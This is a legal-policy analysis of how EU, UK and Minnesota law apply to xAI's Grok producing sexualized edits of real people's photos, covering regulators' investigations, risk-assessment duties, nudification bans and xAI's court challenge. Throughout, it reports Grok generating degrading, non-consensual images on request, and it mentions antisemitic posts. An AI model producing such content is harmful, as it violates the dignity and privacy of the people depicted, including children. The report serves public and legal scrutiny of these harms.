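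### Duties to study and reduce risks

Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022) applies only to very large platforms and search engines. It requires them to assess systemic risks that arise from the design, operation or use of their service, including its "related systems", such as algorithms. Article 35 then requires them to reduce those risks.

These two articles matter most for first-party AI because neither depends on who made a given picture. If a court considered Grok the author, the risk would come from how the service functions, and if it considered the stranger the author, from how people use the service. X has to assess the risk in either case.

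The listed risks also go beyond illegal content. They include harm to human dignity, privacy and the rights of children, as well as gender-based violence and serious damage to mental well-being. Millions of lawful bikini edits could therefore be a systemic risk, although a single one is not. Article 34 also covers text, so it would apply to a chatbot that has sexual conversations with children even if the chatbot never produced an image.

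The assessment must also examine how the rapid and wide spread of illegal content, and of information "incompatible with" the platform's terms and conditions, affects the listed risks. Here the wording isn't limited to what users provide. This is the closest the Act comes to making a company compare its AI's output with its rules for users, though it only requires the company to study the problem. A company that finds a mismatch must act if the mismatch contributes to a systemic risk, but it has no general duty to hold its AI to the standard it sets for users.

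Under Article 35, the measures must be "reasonable, proportionate and effective". The article lists options such as changing a feature's design, testing algorithmic systems and strengthening internal supervision, and leaves the choice to the company. For Grok, X could have refused edits of other people's photographs, checked finished pictures or sent them privately to the requester. The list also includes prominent labels on AI-made images of people that could pass for real. Labels would have done little for the women on X, since the pictures already appeared under Grok's name and were degrading with or without a label.

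X might object that checking every picture amounts to general monitoring of what it transmits or stores, which Article 8 bars the law from requiring. A check inside the generator runs before X has stored or posted anything, so it is easier to defend than a search of all users' uploads.

### The assessment before launch

Platforms must repeat the assessment at least once a year and before they launch any feature "likely to have a critical impact" on the risks. The Act doesn't define "critical impact", so X could argue that a photo editor is an ordinary feature and that nobody could have predicted what people would do with it.

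The argument is weak for the "Edit Image" button. It worked on any picture on the site, X had switched it on for everyone, and users had publicly complained for months that Grok was undressing women on request. The test is what was likely at launch, and X could already have foreseen that people would use the button this way.

This duty is also easier to enforce than the duty to reduce risks. Regulators can check whether a company skipped the assessment by asking for the document, but they have to argue about what was reasonable to show that safeguards were inadequate. Platforms must keep the supporting papers for at least three years and hand them over on request.

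But the company only has to write the risk assessment. It doesn't need the Commission's approval to launch. It could identify a serious risk, adopt a weak safeguard and launch the feature the same day, and the Commission could act only afterward. The public may not see the assessment's results until months later, because the company has three months after receiving its yearly audit report to publish them.

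### The Commission's investigation of Grok

On September 19, 2025, before the surge in sexualized images, the Commission sent X a request for information that included questions about Grok's antisemitic posts from that summer. It also ordered X to preserve documents about Grok. Article 72 allows such orders.

The European Commission opened a formal investigation into X on January 26. According to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission is mainly examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features to its platform in the EU, including the spread of manipulated sexual images and possible CSAM. It is also examining whether X carried out a separate risk assessment for those features before launching them and sent it to the Commission. The announcement says the risks "seem to have materialised",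 which is a suspicion rather than a finding.

On the same day, the Commission extended a case it had opened against X in December 2023 to cover X's switch to a Grok-based system for recommending posts. That raises a different problem, because a recommendation system chooses which posts people see but doesn't write them.

According to the full press release, which IT-Online reprinted, the suspected breaches concern Articles 34(1) and (2), 35(1) and 42(2). The last number looks like a mistake, because Article 42(2) is about reporting on moderation staff, while the duty to send risk assessments to the Commission is in Article 42(4). The list doesn't include Articles 14, 16 or 17, so the Commission is relying on the risk duties for Grok. It is examining X's notice-handling system separately, in the 2023 case.

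X has said little publicly in its defense. *EU opens probe into Musk's Grok chatbot* (Jones, 2026) reported that the company pointed to its January 14 announcement of limits on Grok's image editing. That announcement describes what X did after the surge, but the Commission is mainly asking what it did before. A senior Commission official welcomed the changes but told reporters that they didn't resolve all the problems. The official also said there were grounds to believe that X had made no separate assessment when it introduced Grok's features in Europe. X has not published such an assessment.

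If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine X up to 6% of its total worldwide turnover in the previous financial year. The maximum could be much higher if the Commission counted SpaceX's revenue as well as X's, because the Act bases it on the turnover of an "undertaking", a term that can cover a whole corporate group in EU competition law. The Commission can fine X for negligence, so it wouldn't have to show that anyone at X knew about a particular picture, which is the hardest thing to prove under the US criminal law.

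The case can also end without a fine, if X offers commitments to change its service and the Commission makes them binding.

### No findings after ten months

By early December 2026, the Commission did not appear to have issued preliminary findings about Grok. Preliminary findings formally set out the Commission's case against a company, and it must send them before it can decide that the company broke the law. Vergnolle, writing on December 3, treated the investigation as unfinished. The European Commission (2026) posted a roundup of November's news on November 30 that included findings against TikTok but nothing about X.

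There was also no public sign of interim measures. The Commission can issue these temporary orders in urgent cases before it reaches a decision, but only if there is an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage to users. When it opened the case, the Commission said it might use them if X made no "meaningful adjustments". The sharp fall in sexualized images on Grok's public account probably made such an order harder to justify, but Reuters still got sexualized images of its reporters from Grok in most of its attempts that same week.

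The Amsterdam court issued its ban on March 26, two months after the Commission opened its case. The court could do so because the Commission had taken over only national regulators' power to enforce the Act against X on the same points. Courts can still hear lawsuits under other laws.

The Commission's first case against X suggests how long this one might take. The Commission opened that case on December 18, 2023, and sent preliminary findings on July 12, 2024, according to Slaughter and May's *European Commission finds X in breach of the DSA*. It issued its decision on December 5, 2025, fining X €120 million over matters unrelated to Grok. The Grok investigation has already gone longer without preliminary findings than the first case did. If it took as long overall, a decision would come in January 2028.

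A decision could also take longer. On December 3, 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced preliminary findings about scam advertisements in a case open since April 2024. X changed Grok's image features several times in the first four months of 2026, so a decision in 2028 would probably concern a very different product. It could still settle what companies must do before they launch their next product.

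### Is Grok part of X?

None of the three annual risk reports X has produced assesses Grok. In a forthcoming study of how the Act should have helped prevent the scandal, Vergnolle examines whether Grok belonged in them. Using corporate law and the technical links between X and Grok, she found that Grok comes in three variants rather than being a single service. She concludes that Grok is either part of X's own service or a related system, and that X should have assessed it in either case.

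The absence of Grok from X's earliest report proves little, because that report was due in 2023 and X has built Grok into the platform only since 2024. The reports would also have been too early to cover a button that X added in December 2025. Timing doesn't excuse leaving out Grok's account or its image generator, which were on X well before then.

Vergnolle's conclusion is easiest to accept for Grok's account, which posts in the same threads as everyone else, and for the editing button, which was part of X's website. It is harder to accept for the separate Grok app, because people can use it without opening X. The best argument for including the app is that its pictures can easily end up on X. Even then, X would have to assess only the risk to X, so a picture that someone makes in the app and keeps there would remain outside its duties.

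The app may have few duties of its own. The Act applies to intermediary services, which transmit or store what other people provide, and a chatbot that answers one person at a time doesn't fit that description well. The risk duties apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Vergnolle cites an estimate of 83.5 million monthly users for Grok worldwide in late 2025, so it probably had fewer than 45 million in the EU.

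She also criticizes the assessments X did make. Its reports treat the protection of minors mostly as checking ages and controlling children's access to the platform. In one report, X calls CSAM a "highly adversarial area" but rates its spread on the platform as a "low risk item" because of its existing controls. That rating may have been defensible for uploads of known images, which hash matching can catch, but it was much less defensible once the platform had a tool that could make new ones.

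Vergnolle overstates the evidence when she writes that Grok generated at least 23,000 CSAM images, because the estimate behind that number didn't cover whether the images were illegal. Her argument about what X should have assessed doesn't depend on the number.

### Companies decide what to assess

Vergnolle thinks the larger problem is that platforms choose which services to include in their own reports. If X leaves out Grok, its report can still look complete to someone who reads nothing else. She wants the Commission to use this case to define a "related system" and clarify that companies can't exclude services they have built into their platforms.

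The Act provides some checks. Every very large platform must pay for an independent audit each year, and an auditor could object that the platform's risk assessment omits an important feature, though the audit may come long after the feature launches. Article 41 also requires a compliance team separate from the people who run the product. Its head reports directly to top management and must make sure that the company identifies all the risks. At X, safety staff reportedly struggled to find the right team to contact at xAI, so a compliance officer there might have had trouble learning about a new Grok feature in time.

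The Commission has recently become more willing to reject weak assessments. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), a review for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, gives two examples. The Commission fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million after finding that its assessment relied on general information about online shopping rather than information about Temu's own service. In preliminary findings, it also called Meta's assessment of the risks to children under 13 "incomplete and arbitrary". The Center campaigns for strict enforcement, so it has an interest in presenting these cases as a trend, but both involve the kind of failure the Commission suspects at X.

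Another case shows that the risk duties cover systems the company itself designed. In November, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* announced preliminary findings about the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's recommendations. TikTok's software controls who sees the videos that users make. With Grok, the company's software also makes the picture, so the link between its design and the harm is more direct.

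### Objections from Washington

The Trump administration regards the Act as censorship and a threat to American companies. The US Justice Department announced on September 24 that it had applied to support X's challenge to the €120 million fine at the EU's General Court (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). Brett Shumate, head of the department's civil division, accused the Commission of trying to regulate American companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction". Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replied that the EU had a "sovereign right" to make laws protecting its citizens and that the Commission had plenty of evidence.

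Shumate's objection is hard to reconcile with the Act, which applies to any service offered to people in the EU, wherever the company is based. X also has an Irish company, and Ireland's regulator is helping with the investigation of Grok. If the General Court accepted the jurisdiction argument, its ruling could undermine the Grok case too. Annulling the fine for a reason specific to the earlier case, such as a mistake about advertising records, would have little effect on the Grok case.

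The complaint about censorship is stronger. A duty to reduce "negative effects" is vague, and a company facing a fine of 6% of its turnover may block lawful material to be safe. Article 35 requires companies to consider freedom of expression when they choose their measures, but it doesn't specify how much weight to give it. The complaint is weaker against the duty to assess a feature before launch, because that duty doesn't require X to remove or block anything.

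Vergnolle worries that American pressure will lead the Commission to enforce the Act less vigorously. There is no public evidence that this pressure has slowed the investigation of Grok, and the findings against Meta in December suggest that the Commission is still willing to pursue American companies. It could find it harder to fine Musk's companies, since the Justice Department has already intervened on their side. Vergnolle also questions whether the EU needed new rules, such as the ban on nudification tools that took effect the week she was writing, when it had not yet enforced its existing ones.

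## Does the UK Online Safety Act cover what a platform's chatbot makes?

Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act, the UK's law on harmful online content. The Act probably covers the sexualized pictures Grok posted on X, but it largely does not cover an image that someone makes in the separate Grok app and does not share.

### Three kinds of service

The *Online Safety Act 2023* regulates three kinds of online service, not AI output as such. The first is user-to-user services, such as X, where people may encounter content that other users have generated, uploaded or shared. The other two are search services and services that publish pornography. User-to-user and search services must assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, while pornography services must keep children out.

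In February 2026, Ofcom explained that a chatbot escapes the Act altogether if it meets three conditions:

- People can interact only with the chatbot, not with other users.
- It doesn't search multiple websites or databases to answer them.
- It can't generate pornographic content.

The Grok app probably doesn't meet all three, since it can search the web and people used it to make sexual images in January. But failing a condition triggers only the duties tied to it. A company whose chatbot searches the web has duties about the search results, and a company whose chatbot can make pornography has to check users' ages. Neither duty would stop an adult from using Grok to make an illegal image of a colleague.

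Ofcom has already applied the age rules to AI tools. Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* (2026) mentions a penalty against a nudification site that lacked robust age checks. Such a site could satisfy those rules by blocking children while still making fake nudes for adults, though Parliament has since legislated against the tools themselves.

### One image in three places

Suppose a man in Leeds uploads a colleague's photograph and asks Grok for a nude version of it.

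If he asks on X and Grok's account posts the picture, other users can see it on a user-to-user service. Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis, considers Grok "clearly in scope" in this setting. X must then take proportionate measures to keep people from encountering such pictures and remove them swiftly once it knows about them.

If he makes the picture in the Grok app and doesn't share it, the duties on illegal content don't apply, because no other user can see the picture and Grok didn't find it through a search. The colleague has still lost control of her image, and he can publish the picture whenever he likes.

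If a user makes the picture in the app and then uploads it to X, it becomes ordinary user content there. X has to deal with it, but the app still has no duty to prevent more pictures like it.

He could also share it through a public link from Grok, like those WIRED reviewed in June. Ofcom's explanation is ambiguous about whether the Act covers pictures that could be shared but haven't been. The main text includes an image if it "can be shared with other users of the chatbot", so a share button might be enough to bring even unshared pictures within the Act. But a note describes covered content as "shared by users with each other", which would include only the pictures people actually share. The note's wording fits the Act better, since nobody else can encounter a picture in a private chat until its maker creates a link.

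### Is Grok a user of X?

Even on X, the Act's wording leaves some doubt. The illegal content duties for user-to-user services cover only user-generated content. Under section 55 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, a bot counts as a user only if it interacts with users' content and is not "controlled by or on behalf of the provider".

Grok's account interacts with users, but Musk's companies control it. *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI*, by the law firm Taylor Wessing, concludes that output from accounts the provider controls is not user-generated. If that settles the matter, X would have to act on a nude picture that a user uploaded but not on the same picture if its own AI produced it.

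X could point out that the UK investigation concerns its Irish company, X Internet Unlimited Company, while xAI runs Grok. That separation might help X in an American court, but it could hurt it in the UK, because if xAI doesn't control Grok on X's behalf, Grok counts as a user and its posts are user-generated content.

Ofcom has a better argument in the same section, under which content counts as a user's if the user generates it with "software or an automated tool applied by the user". Taylor Wessing notes that the test is who applies the tool, not who controls it. The stranger who tags Grok and asks for a bikini image is applying a tool, so the result can be the stranger's content even though it appears under Grok's name. X's terms also class Grok's outputs as the user's content.

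The section also defines "provider content", which includes material published through "an automated tool or algorithm made available on the service by the provider". That describes Grok's replies well. But the definition applies only to an exemption for comments and reviews, and it doesn't cover content that is also user-generated.

The argument from the user's request is strong for edits a user requested but weaker for material nobody asked for, such as some of Grok's Nazi references in July 2025. Content is also illegal under the Act only if there are reasonable grounds to infer that someone committed an offense, including any intention the offense requires. Taylor Wessing questions whether a chatbot can have an intention. When a user requested a picture, Ofcom can consider that user's intention.

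X must also manage the risk of people using its service to commit priority offenses, the crimes the Act gives most weight. This duty depends less on who made the picture. Priority offenses already include sharing intimate images without consent. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) reports that creating or requesting such images of adults will also become a priority offense. X would then have to consider the risk of people making criminal requests to Grok, even if a court decided that Grok's replies were not user content.

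### Ofcom's investigation of X

Ofcom contacted X on January 5, 2026, and gave it until January 9 to explain itself, according to GRC Report's *Ofcom Turns Up the Heat on AI & Platform Safety*. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on January 12 and sent X legally binding demands for information the following week.

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) mainly concerns whether X properly assessed the risk of illegal content, took proportionate steps to prevent it and removed it quickly. These duties had applied since March 2025, about nine months before X added its editing button. According to Katten, a service must also update its risk assessment before making any significant change, much as the EU requires.

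On February 3, Ofcom said it was "currently unable to investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service". It was not investigating xAI, but was considering whether to do so over age checks for pornography. Limits in the law prevented Ofcom from investigating the images, so the lack of an investigation did not clear the Grok app.

On October 14, Ofcom narrowed the case to focus on illegal content and set aside X's duties to children. It had found that accounts without a completed age check could reach pornography on X that was supposed to be restricted to adults, but only under specific conditions. The problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and X fixed it at once. Ofcom made no finding on the duties to children and may return to them.

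The narrower case still covers child sexual abuse material, because it is illegal content. The part Ofcom set aside mainly concerns children's exposure to material that adults can legally see.

If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, it must first issue a provisional notice and let the company respond. It can then impose a fine of up to a tenth of the company's qualifying revenue worldwide, or £18 million if that is higher. If a very serious failure continues, Ofcom can also ask a court to make advertisers and payment companies stop dealing with a service, or to make internet providers block it in the UK.

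Ofcom said in October that it aimed to publish another update before the end of the year. None had appeared by early December, so after nearly eleven months Ofcom had still not published a provisional finding against X.

### Data protection and the creation offense

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, opened an investigation of X and xAI on February 3, covering the development and deployment of Grok. According to Ofcom, the ICO will examine whether the companies used personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and whether they had safeguards against generating harmful manipulated images from that data.

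The ICO's powers come from UK data protection law, as Computing's *How many regulators does it take to tackle deepfake pornography?* explains, so the regulator doesn't have to show that Grok is a user-to-user service. A photograph of an identifiable woman is personal data whether Grok posts the altered version on X or shows it only to the man who asked for it. The ICO can therefore examine the Grok app as well as X. The Amsterdam court relied on similar EU law when it held both companies responsible.

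Criminal law now also covers images that are kept private, but it applies to the user. Since February 6, 2026, it has been an offense to create an intimate image of an adult without consent or to request one, even if nobody posts it. The offenses come from the Data (Use and Access) Act, and the government announced during the scandal that it would bring them into force. They can't apply to earlier requests, including the whole surge of late December and early January.

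Requesting such an image is itself an offense, so the man in Leeds might break the law even if Grok refused. But the police would have to learn what he typed in a private chat, and the company may be the only other party that knows.

Convicting the company would be harder. Since June 29, under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, an organization commits an offense if a senior manager commits it while acting within their authority. But a manager who approves an image generator hasn't obviously created or requested any particular picture. There is also an exception for some conduct entirely outside the UK, which could matter for a company run from the United States.

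The same Act gives user-to-user and search services 48 hours to remove an intimate image after a valid report. Osborne Clarke adds that failing to comply with an Ofcom decision on such images can be a crime. The duty applies to those two kinds of service, so it would not cover a chatbot that doesn't search and whose pictures stay private.

### Bringing other chatbots into the Act

To close this gap, the House of Lords voted on March 18 to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026). The government preferred to extend the Online Safety Act instead. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on April 29, gives ministers the power to do that.

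It defines an AI service as any internet service that can generate AI content, even if only part of the service can. This is broad enough to cover both the Grok app and X. Ministers can give such services the duties on illegal content that user-to-user services already have, including risk assessment, and can rewrite the Act's provisions on bots. For this purpose, the definition of illegal AI-generated content drops the restriction to user-generated content, so new rules could cover Grok's own posts without any dispute over who applied the tool.

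The power concerns illegal content and priority offenses, so it would not necessarily cover a chatbot that flirts with a child without breaking the law, which some of Meta's internal standards allowed. It also has no effect until ministers make regulations and Parliament approves them. Ministers had until December 31, 2026, to lay either draft regulations or a progress report before Parliament.

On December 8, the government opened a seven-week consultation. The culture department's announcement, *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (DCMS, 2026), cites Ofcom's inability to investigate the Grok app as it had investigated X. The proposals cover chatbots and image, video and audio generators, and providers would face the same maximum fines as other regulated services. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reports that ministers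 propose a new category of AI services under Ofcom and are asking only how to close the gap. The consultation ends on January 26, 2027, and the government plans to lay regulations later that year.

Ofcom's codes of practice, which recommend ways for services to meet their existing duties, are changing sooner. The minister for online safety announced amendments on November 16 (Murray, 2026, *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*). The amendments recommend that relevant services use technology to detect previously unidentified child abuse images, which could catch newly generated ones. They also recommend banning users who "generate, share or upload" child abuse content, but this would leave the generator itself unchanged.

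### Acting before an investigation ends

Ofcom's investigation has taken far longer than Grok's surge did. Smith (2026), a lawyer who writes about internet regulation, argues in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* that a law giving a regulator such wide discretion needs safeguards, and that these take time. Ofcom has to consult on its policies, gather robust evidence, respect human rights law and hear companies before it decides against them. Smith also reports the opposite complaint, that the Act encourages platforms to remove too much lawful content.

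In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Ofcom's head of online safety suggested a new power to make a service take interim action in urgent cases (Griffiths, 2026). Ofcom can already ask a court for an interim order to disrupt a service, but it must show that the service is probably breaking the law and that the harm is too serious to wait. Griffiths wrote that this takes nearly as much evidence as a full order. He suggested a lower threshold: grounds to suspect a breach, urgency, and a risk of serious harm.

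The new power would be more useful in a case like Grok's because Ofcom could act without going to court. In early January, it might have ordered X to stop Grok from editing photographs of real people while Ofcom investigated. X announced its own block on January 14, so an order would have taken effect at most several days sooner. Those days would have mattered at the rate Grok was posting, and the order could also have covered more than X chose to block.

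With such a power, Ofcom could order a company to withdraw a lawful feature because of a suspicion that later proves wrong. Griffiths accepted that the power would need "appropriate limits and safeguards". A short time limit and a quick appeal would reduce the damage from a mistake, and pausing one image editor is much less drastic than blocking all of X.

Fines have not been a reliable substitute. By October 6, Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, totaling more than £7 million, but only two had paid, for a total of £135,000. Most of the fined providers were small companies based overseas, and Griffiths expects larger ones to be more likely to pay. Even with the new power, Ofcom could give interim orders only to regulated services, so it couldn't stop the Grok app from making illegal images in private until ministers extended the Act.

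## Do bans on nudification tools close the gap?

Removal rules and lawsuits usually apply after someone has made an image, and the UK's Online Safety Act largely doesn't cover images that stay in a private chat. In 2026 the EU and the US state of Minnesota banned companies from offering AI that undresses people. Under such a law, the company is at fault for supplying the tool, regardless of whether Grok or a user posted the picture or whether the victim ever found it.

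Michael McNamara, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the EU ban, said victims previously had to seek a remedy after discovering an image. "Now we are stopping it at source," he said in a statement quoted in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026).

### What the EU ban prohibits

The ban is part of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI systems. The amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 did not include it. The Council, which represents national governments, added it in March 2026, two months after the Grok scandal, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) records a vote of 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, on a whole package that also delayed many of the AI Act's other duties. The vote therefore doesn't show how many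 members supported the ban. The ban has applied since December 2, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) bans AI systems that make or alter realistic pictures, video, sound or other material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The ban covers placing these systems on the market, putting them into service and using them. A parallel clause covers AI that makes child sexual abuse material.

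A provider, meaning the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, breaks the ban if the system is intended to make such material, as a dedicated undressing app is. The provider of a general tool like Grok also breaks it if the tool lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and forbidden images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that doesn't require significant technical changes.

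The introduction to the regulation lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, checking requests and outputs, and detecting abuse. These safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely. The provider must allow for foreseeable misuse, including foreseeable attempts to get around the safeguards, so it can't excuse a weak filter just by blaming determined users. It must also correct misuse that it observes or that people report.

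Under the AI Act, a "deployer" is a person or organization that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system in order to make the forbidden material. The stranger who tags Grok for his own amusement is probably not a deployer, so his legal risk comes from national criminal law rather than the AI Act. The company is also unlikely to break the ban as a deployer, since it runs Grok's account to answer requests of all kinds, and it is mainly exposed as the provider.

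### The bikini problem

The EU ban would not cover most of the pictures that caused the scandal. It applies to pictures that show genitals, the pubic area, the anus, exposed buttocks or exposed female breasts, and the regulation's introduction expressly excludes realistic, partly nude pictures that show none of these. Some of Grok's more revealing edits might fall under the ban, but an ordinary bikini picture would not.

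The clause on children has a similar limit. It relies on a 2011 directive that focuses on sexually explicit conduct and sexual organs, so it may not cover a picture that puts a girl in swimwear. X's rule against sexualizing an identifiable adult without consent is broader than the EU ban, so X could break that rule through Grok without breaking the AI Act.

The EU ban treats consensual images differently. A woman may ask an AI tool for a nude picture of herself, but a provider that sells a tool for this purpose must have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent. Providers of general chatbots that can't check who is in a photograph will probably find it easier to refuse such requests.

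### Who enforces the EU ban

The European Commission's AI Office enforces Grok's compliance with the AI Act's ban on nudification tools. It alone supervises AI systems built into very large platforms, including Grok on X. It also supervises systems made by the same company or corporate group as their underlying model, including the separate Grok app. The Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act are hard to apply to private images in that app, but the AI Act's ban applies wherever the company offers the tool.

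The AI Office can inspect a company's premises, demand access to its systems, fine it and order it to withdraw a product. But for AI inside a very large platform, the "first point of entry" under the regulation is the platform's risk assessment, safeguards and audit under the Digital Services Act. X's three annual risk reports don't assess Grok, so the AI Office could begin with documents that leave out the product it needs to examine. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the ban.

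Evidence the Commission has already gathered may not help it much in enforcing the AI Act. It can use information obtained under the Digital Services Act for that purpose only if the company agrees. The Commission has been investigating Grok under the Digital Services Act since January, but X has little reason to let it reuse the evidence.

National authorities enforce the ban against most other tools, including many dedicated undressing apps. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reported that 81 members of the European Parliament had warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework to enforce it. A national authority that suspects Grok of breaking the ban can ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office must say within four months whether it will.

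The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). An undressing site with a turnover of €2 million would therefore face a fine of at most €140,000. An order to withdraw the tool would hurt such a business more, if an authority could find the people who run it.

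### Minnesota's broader law

Minnesota's ban on nudification tools arose from abuse by a man the victims trusted. At a hearing in February 2026, three women testified that he had made fake sexual images of them and dozens of others. One of them, Jessica Guistolise, had considered him a close friend for more than 20 years. She said he had taken a family photograph from her private Facebook account. The legislature passed the bill with one vote against, and the law took effect on August 1.

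The law applies to website operators, software developers and others who let people use nudification technology. *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes the law's definition of nudification. The altered picture must show an intimate part that the original did not, and it must be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe the part belongs to the person shown.

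Minnesota defines "intimate part" much more broadly than the EU does. It borrowed the definition from its sexual assault law, which includes the inner thigh as well as the genital area, groin, buttocks and breast. If Grok replaces a woman's jeans with a bikini, the picture shows intimate parts that the photograph didn't. The state's lawyers accept this reading, writing that the law covers a fully clothed person whom AI depicts in a Speedo but not a competitive swimmer photographed in one.

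The penalty can reach $500,000 per violation, and victims can sue for damages. Liability is strict, so a company is liable even if it did not know about the image or tried to prevent it, and even if the person shown consented, according to an interview on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026). xAI calculated that a business whose users generated 100,000 such images could owe $50 billion, TechSpot reported. A court could impose far less than that maximum, but SpaceX's reserve for lawsuits over Grok and other matters, which the state puts at more than half a billion dollars, would cover only about 1,000 maximum penalties.

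### xAI's challenge to the Minnesota law

xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on July 27, five days before the law took effect. It argues that the law violates the First Amendment because it restricts pictures according to their content and covers too many lawful ones. The company accepts that the state has a legitimate interest in stopping people from spreading fake nude images without consent.

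The case partly depends on whose speech is at stake. The state says that Grok Imagine is a tool and that its users, not xAI, express themselves with it. It also argues that xAI can't defend those users' rights in court, because the company forbids them to undress people and has sued one for doing so. xAI replies that it may challenge an overbroad law on other people's behalf.

US courts normally uphold a law that restricts speech because of its content only if the law serves a compelling interest and uses the least restrictive means. Minnesota says its ban avoids this stricter test because it regulates a product feature. But the law identifies the forbidden feature by what the resulting pictures show, so a judge could reasonably see it as a rule about content.

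The argument could also hurt the state. To distinguish a tool from content, the state's lawyers quoted *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software*, which protected a social network's operator under Section 230. If Grok merely helps users create their own pictures, xAI looks more like a host. That could strengthen a Section 230 defense, and Section 230 overrides conflicting state laws.

### Is the law too broad?

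One of xAI's examples is a satirical picture of a male politician as a shirtless strongman. Few people would call a picture of a man's bare chest a nude, and the law has no exception for political, artistic, medical or educational value.

The state responds that the law exempts satire, because a reasonable person would not mistake a parody for a real picture. It also says that anyone who wants a picture of the strongman can make one in Photoshop, because the law exempts work that depends substantially on a human creator's own skill.

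Neither answer is fully convincing. The setting can make a photorealistic picture an obvious joke even when the chest in it looks entirely real, and the law's test concerns the body part. Photoshop also now has AI tools, so the line between human skill and automatic editing is harder to draw than the state suggests. The EU ban would not cover this picture because it doesn't count a man's chest as an intimate part.

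On consent, the state says that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one. That is true of most such pictures, but the ban still stops her from using a lawful product to make a lawful image of her own body. Minnesota's rule is easier to enforce because a company can't escape liability by claiming it thought the person had agreed.

xAI also argues that other laws already deal with the problem, including the federal Take It Down Act. The state's reply is stronger here. Those laws mostly require someone to find the image or identify the person who made it, and according to evidence lawmakers received, more than half of victims don't know who targeted them. The state also cites xAI's own figure of more than 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in 2026 as proof that existing laws haven't stopped the abuse. It compares them to setting out buckets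 in a flooding room instead of stopping the leak.

To have the whole law struck down, xAI must show that the law's unconstitutional uses are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. The state says xAI offered examples of lawful pictures but no evidence of how common they are. Courts have ruled differently on state laws against election deepfakes. Fortune (2026) reported that a court had blocked California's law on free-speech grounds, while Minnesota's had so far survived a challenge.

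### Two refusals and a reversal

On July 31, federal judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law, noting that xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed it to challenge it (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026). Challengers to Minnesota's ban on prediction markets, which was due to take effect on the same day as the nudification law, moved faster and had filed three lawsuits by early June. Even Techdirt's *Judge To xAI*, which doesn't see the delay as the whole story, called it "kind of silly".

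On September 4, Frank also refused to block the law for the duration of the lawsuit. He wrote that the delay "strongly suggests a lack of irreparable harm" and that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State", according to *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). He did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment.

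By then xAI had already changed Grok in Minnesota, and Frank took those changes into account, according to eWeek's *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*. The changes are some of the best evidence that a tool ban can work. In January, X had promised that, outside Grok's public account, it would block pictures of real people in revealing clothing only where they were illegal. Minnesota made them illegal, and the company changed Grok there. A company employee also told the court that xAI can switch off the editing feature selectively. No published test shows how well the changes worked.

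The law was in effect for about two months. On October 2, the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, put it on hold while xAI appeals, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). xAI had disputed Frank's finding about the delay and said that Grok Imagine had "rigorous protections" against sexualized images of real people. The one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). It is therefore hard to tell whether the judges think the law is unconstitutional, but they normally consider an appeal's chances before granting such a request. No later ruling was public by early December.

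### The British ban

In January 2026, the UK's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told Parliament that the Crime and Policing Bill would make it illegal for companies to supply tools designed to create non-consensual intimate images. The bill, which became law in April, also targets image generators made or adapted to produce child sexual abuse images. These measures apply to suppliers, while Britain's offense of creating an intimate image applies to the tool's user.

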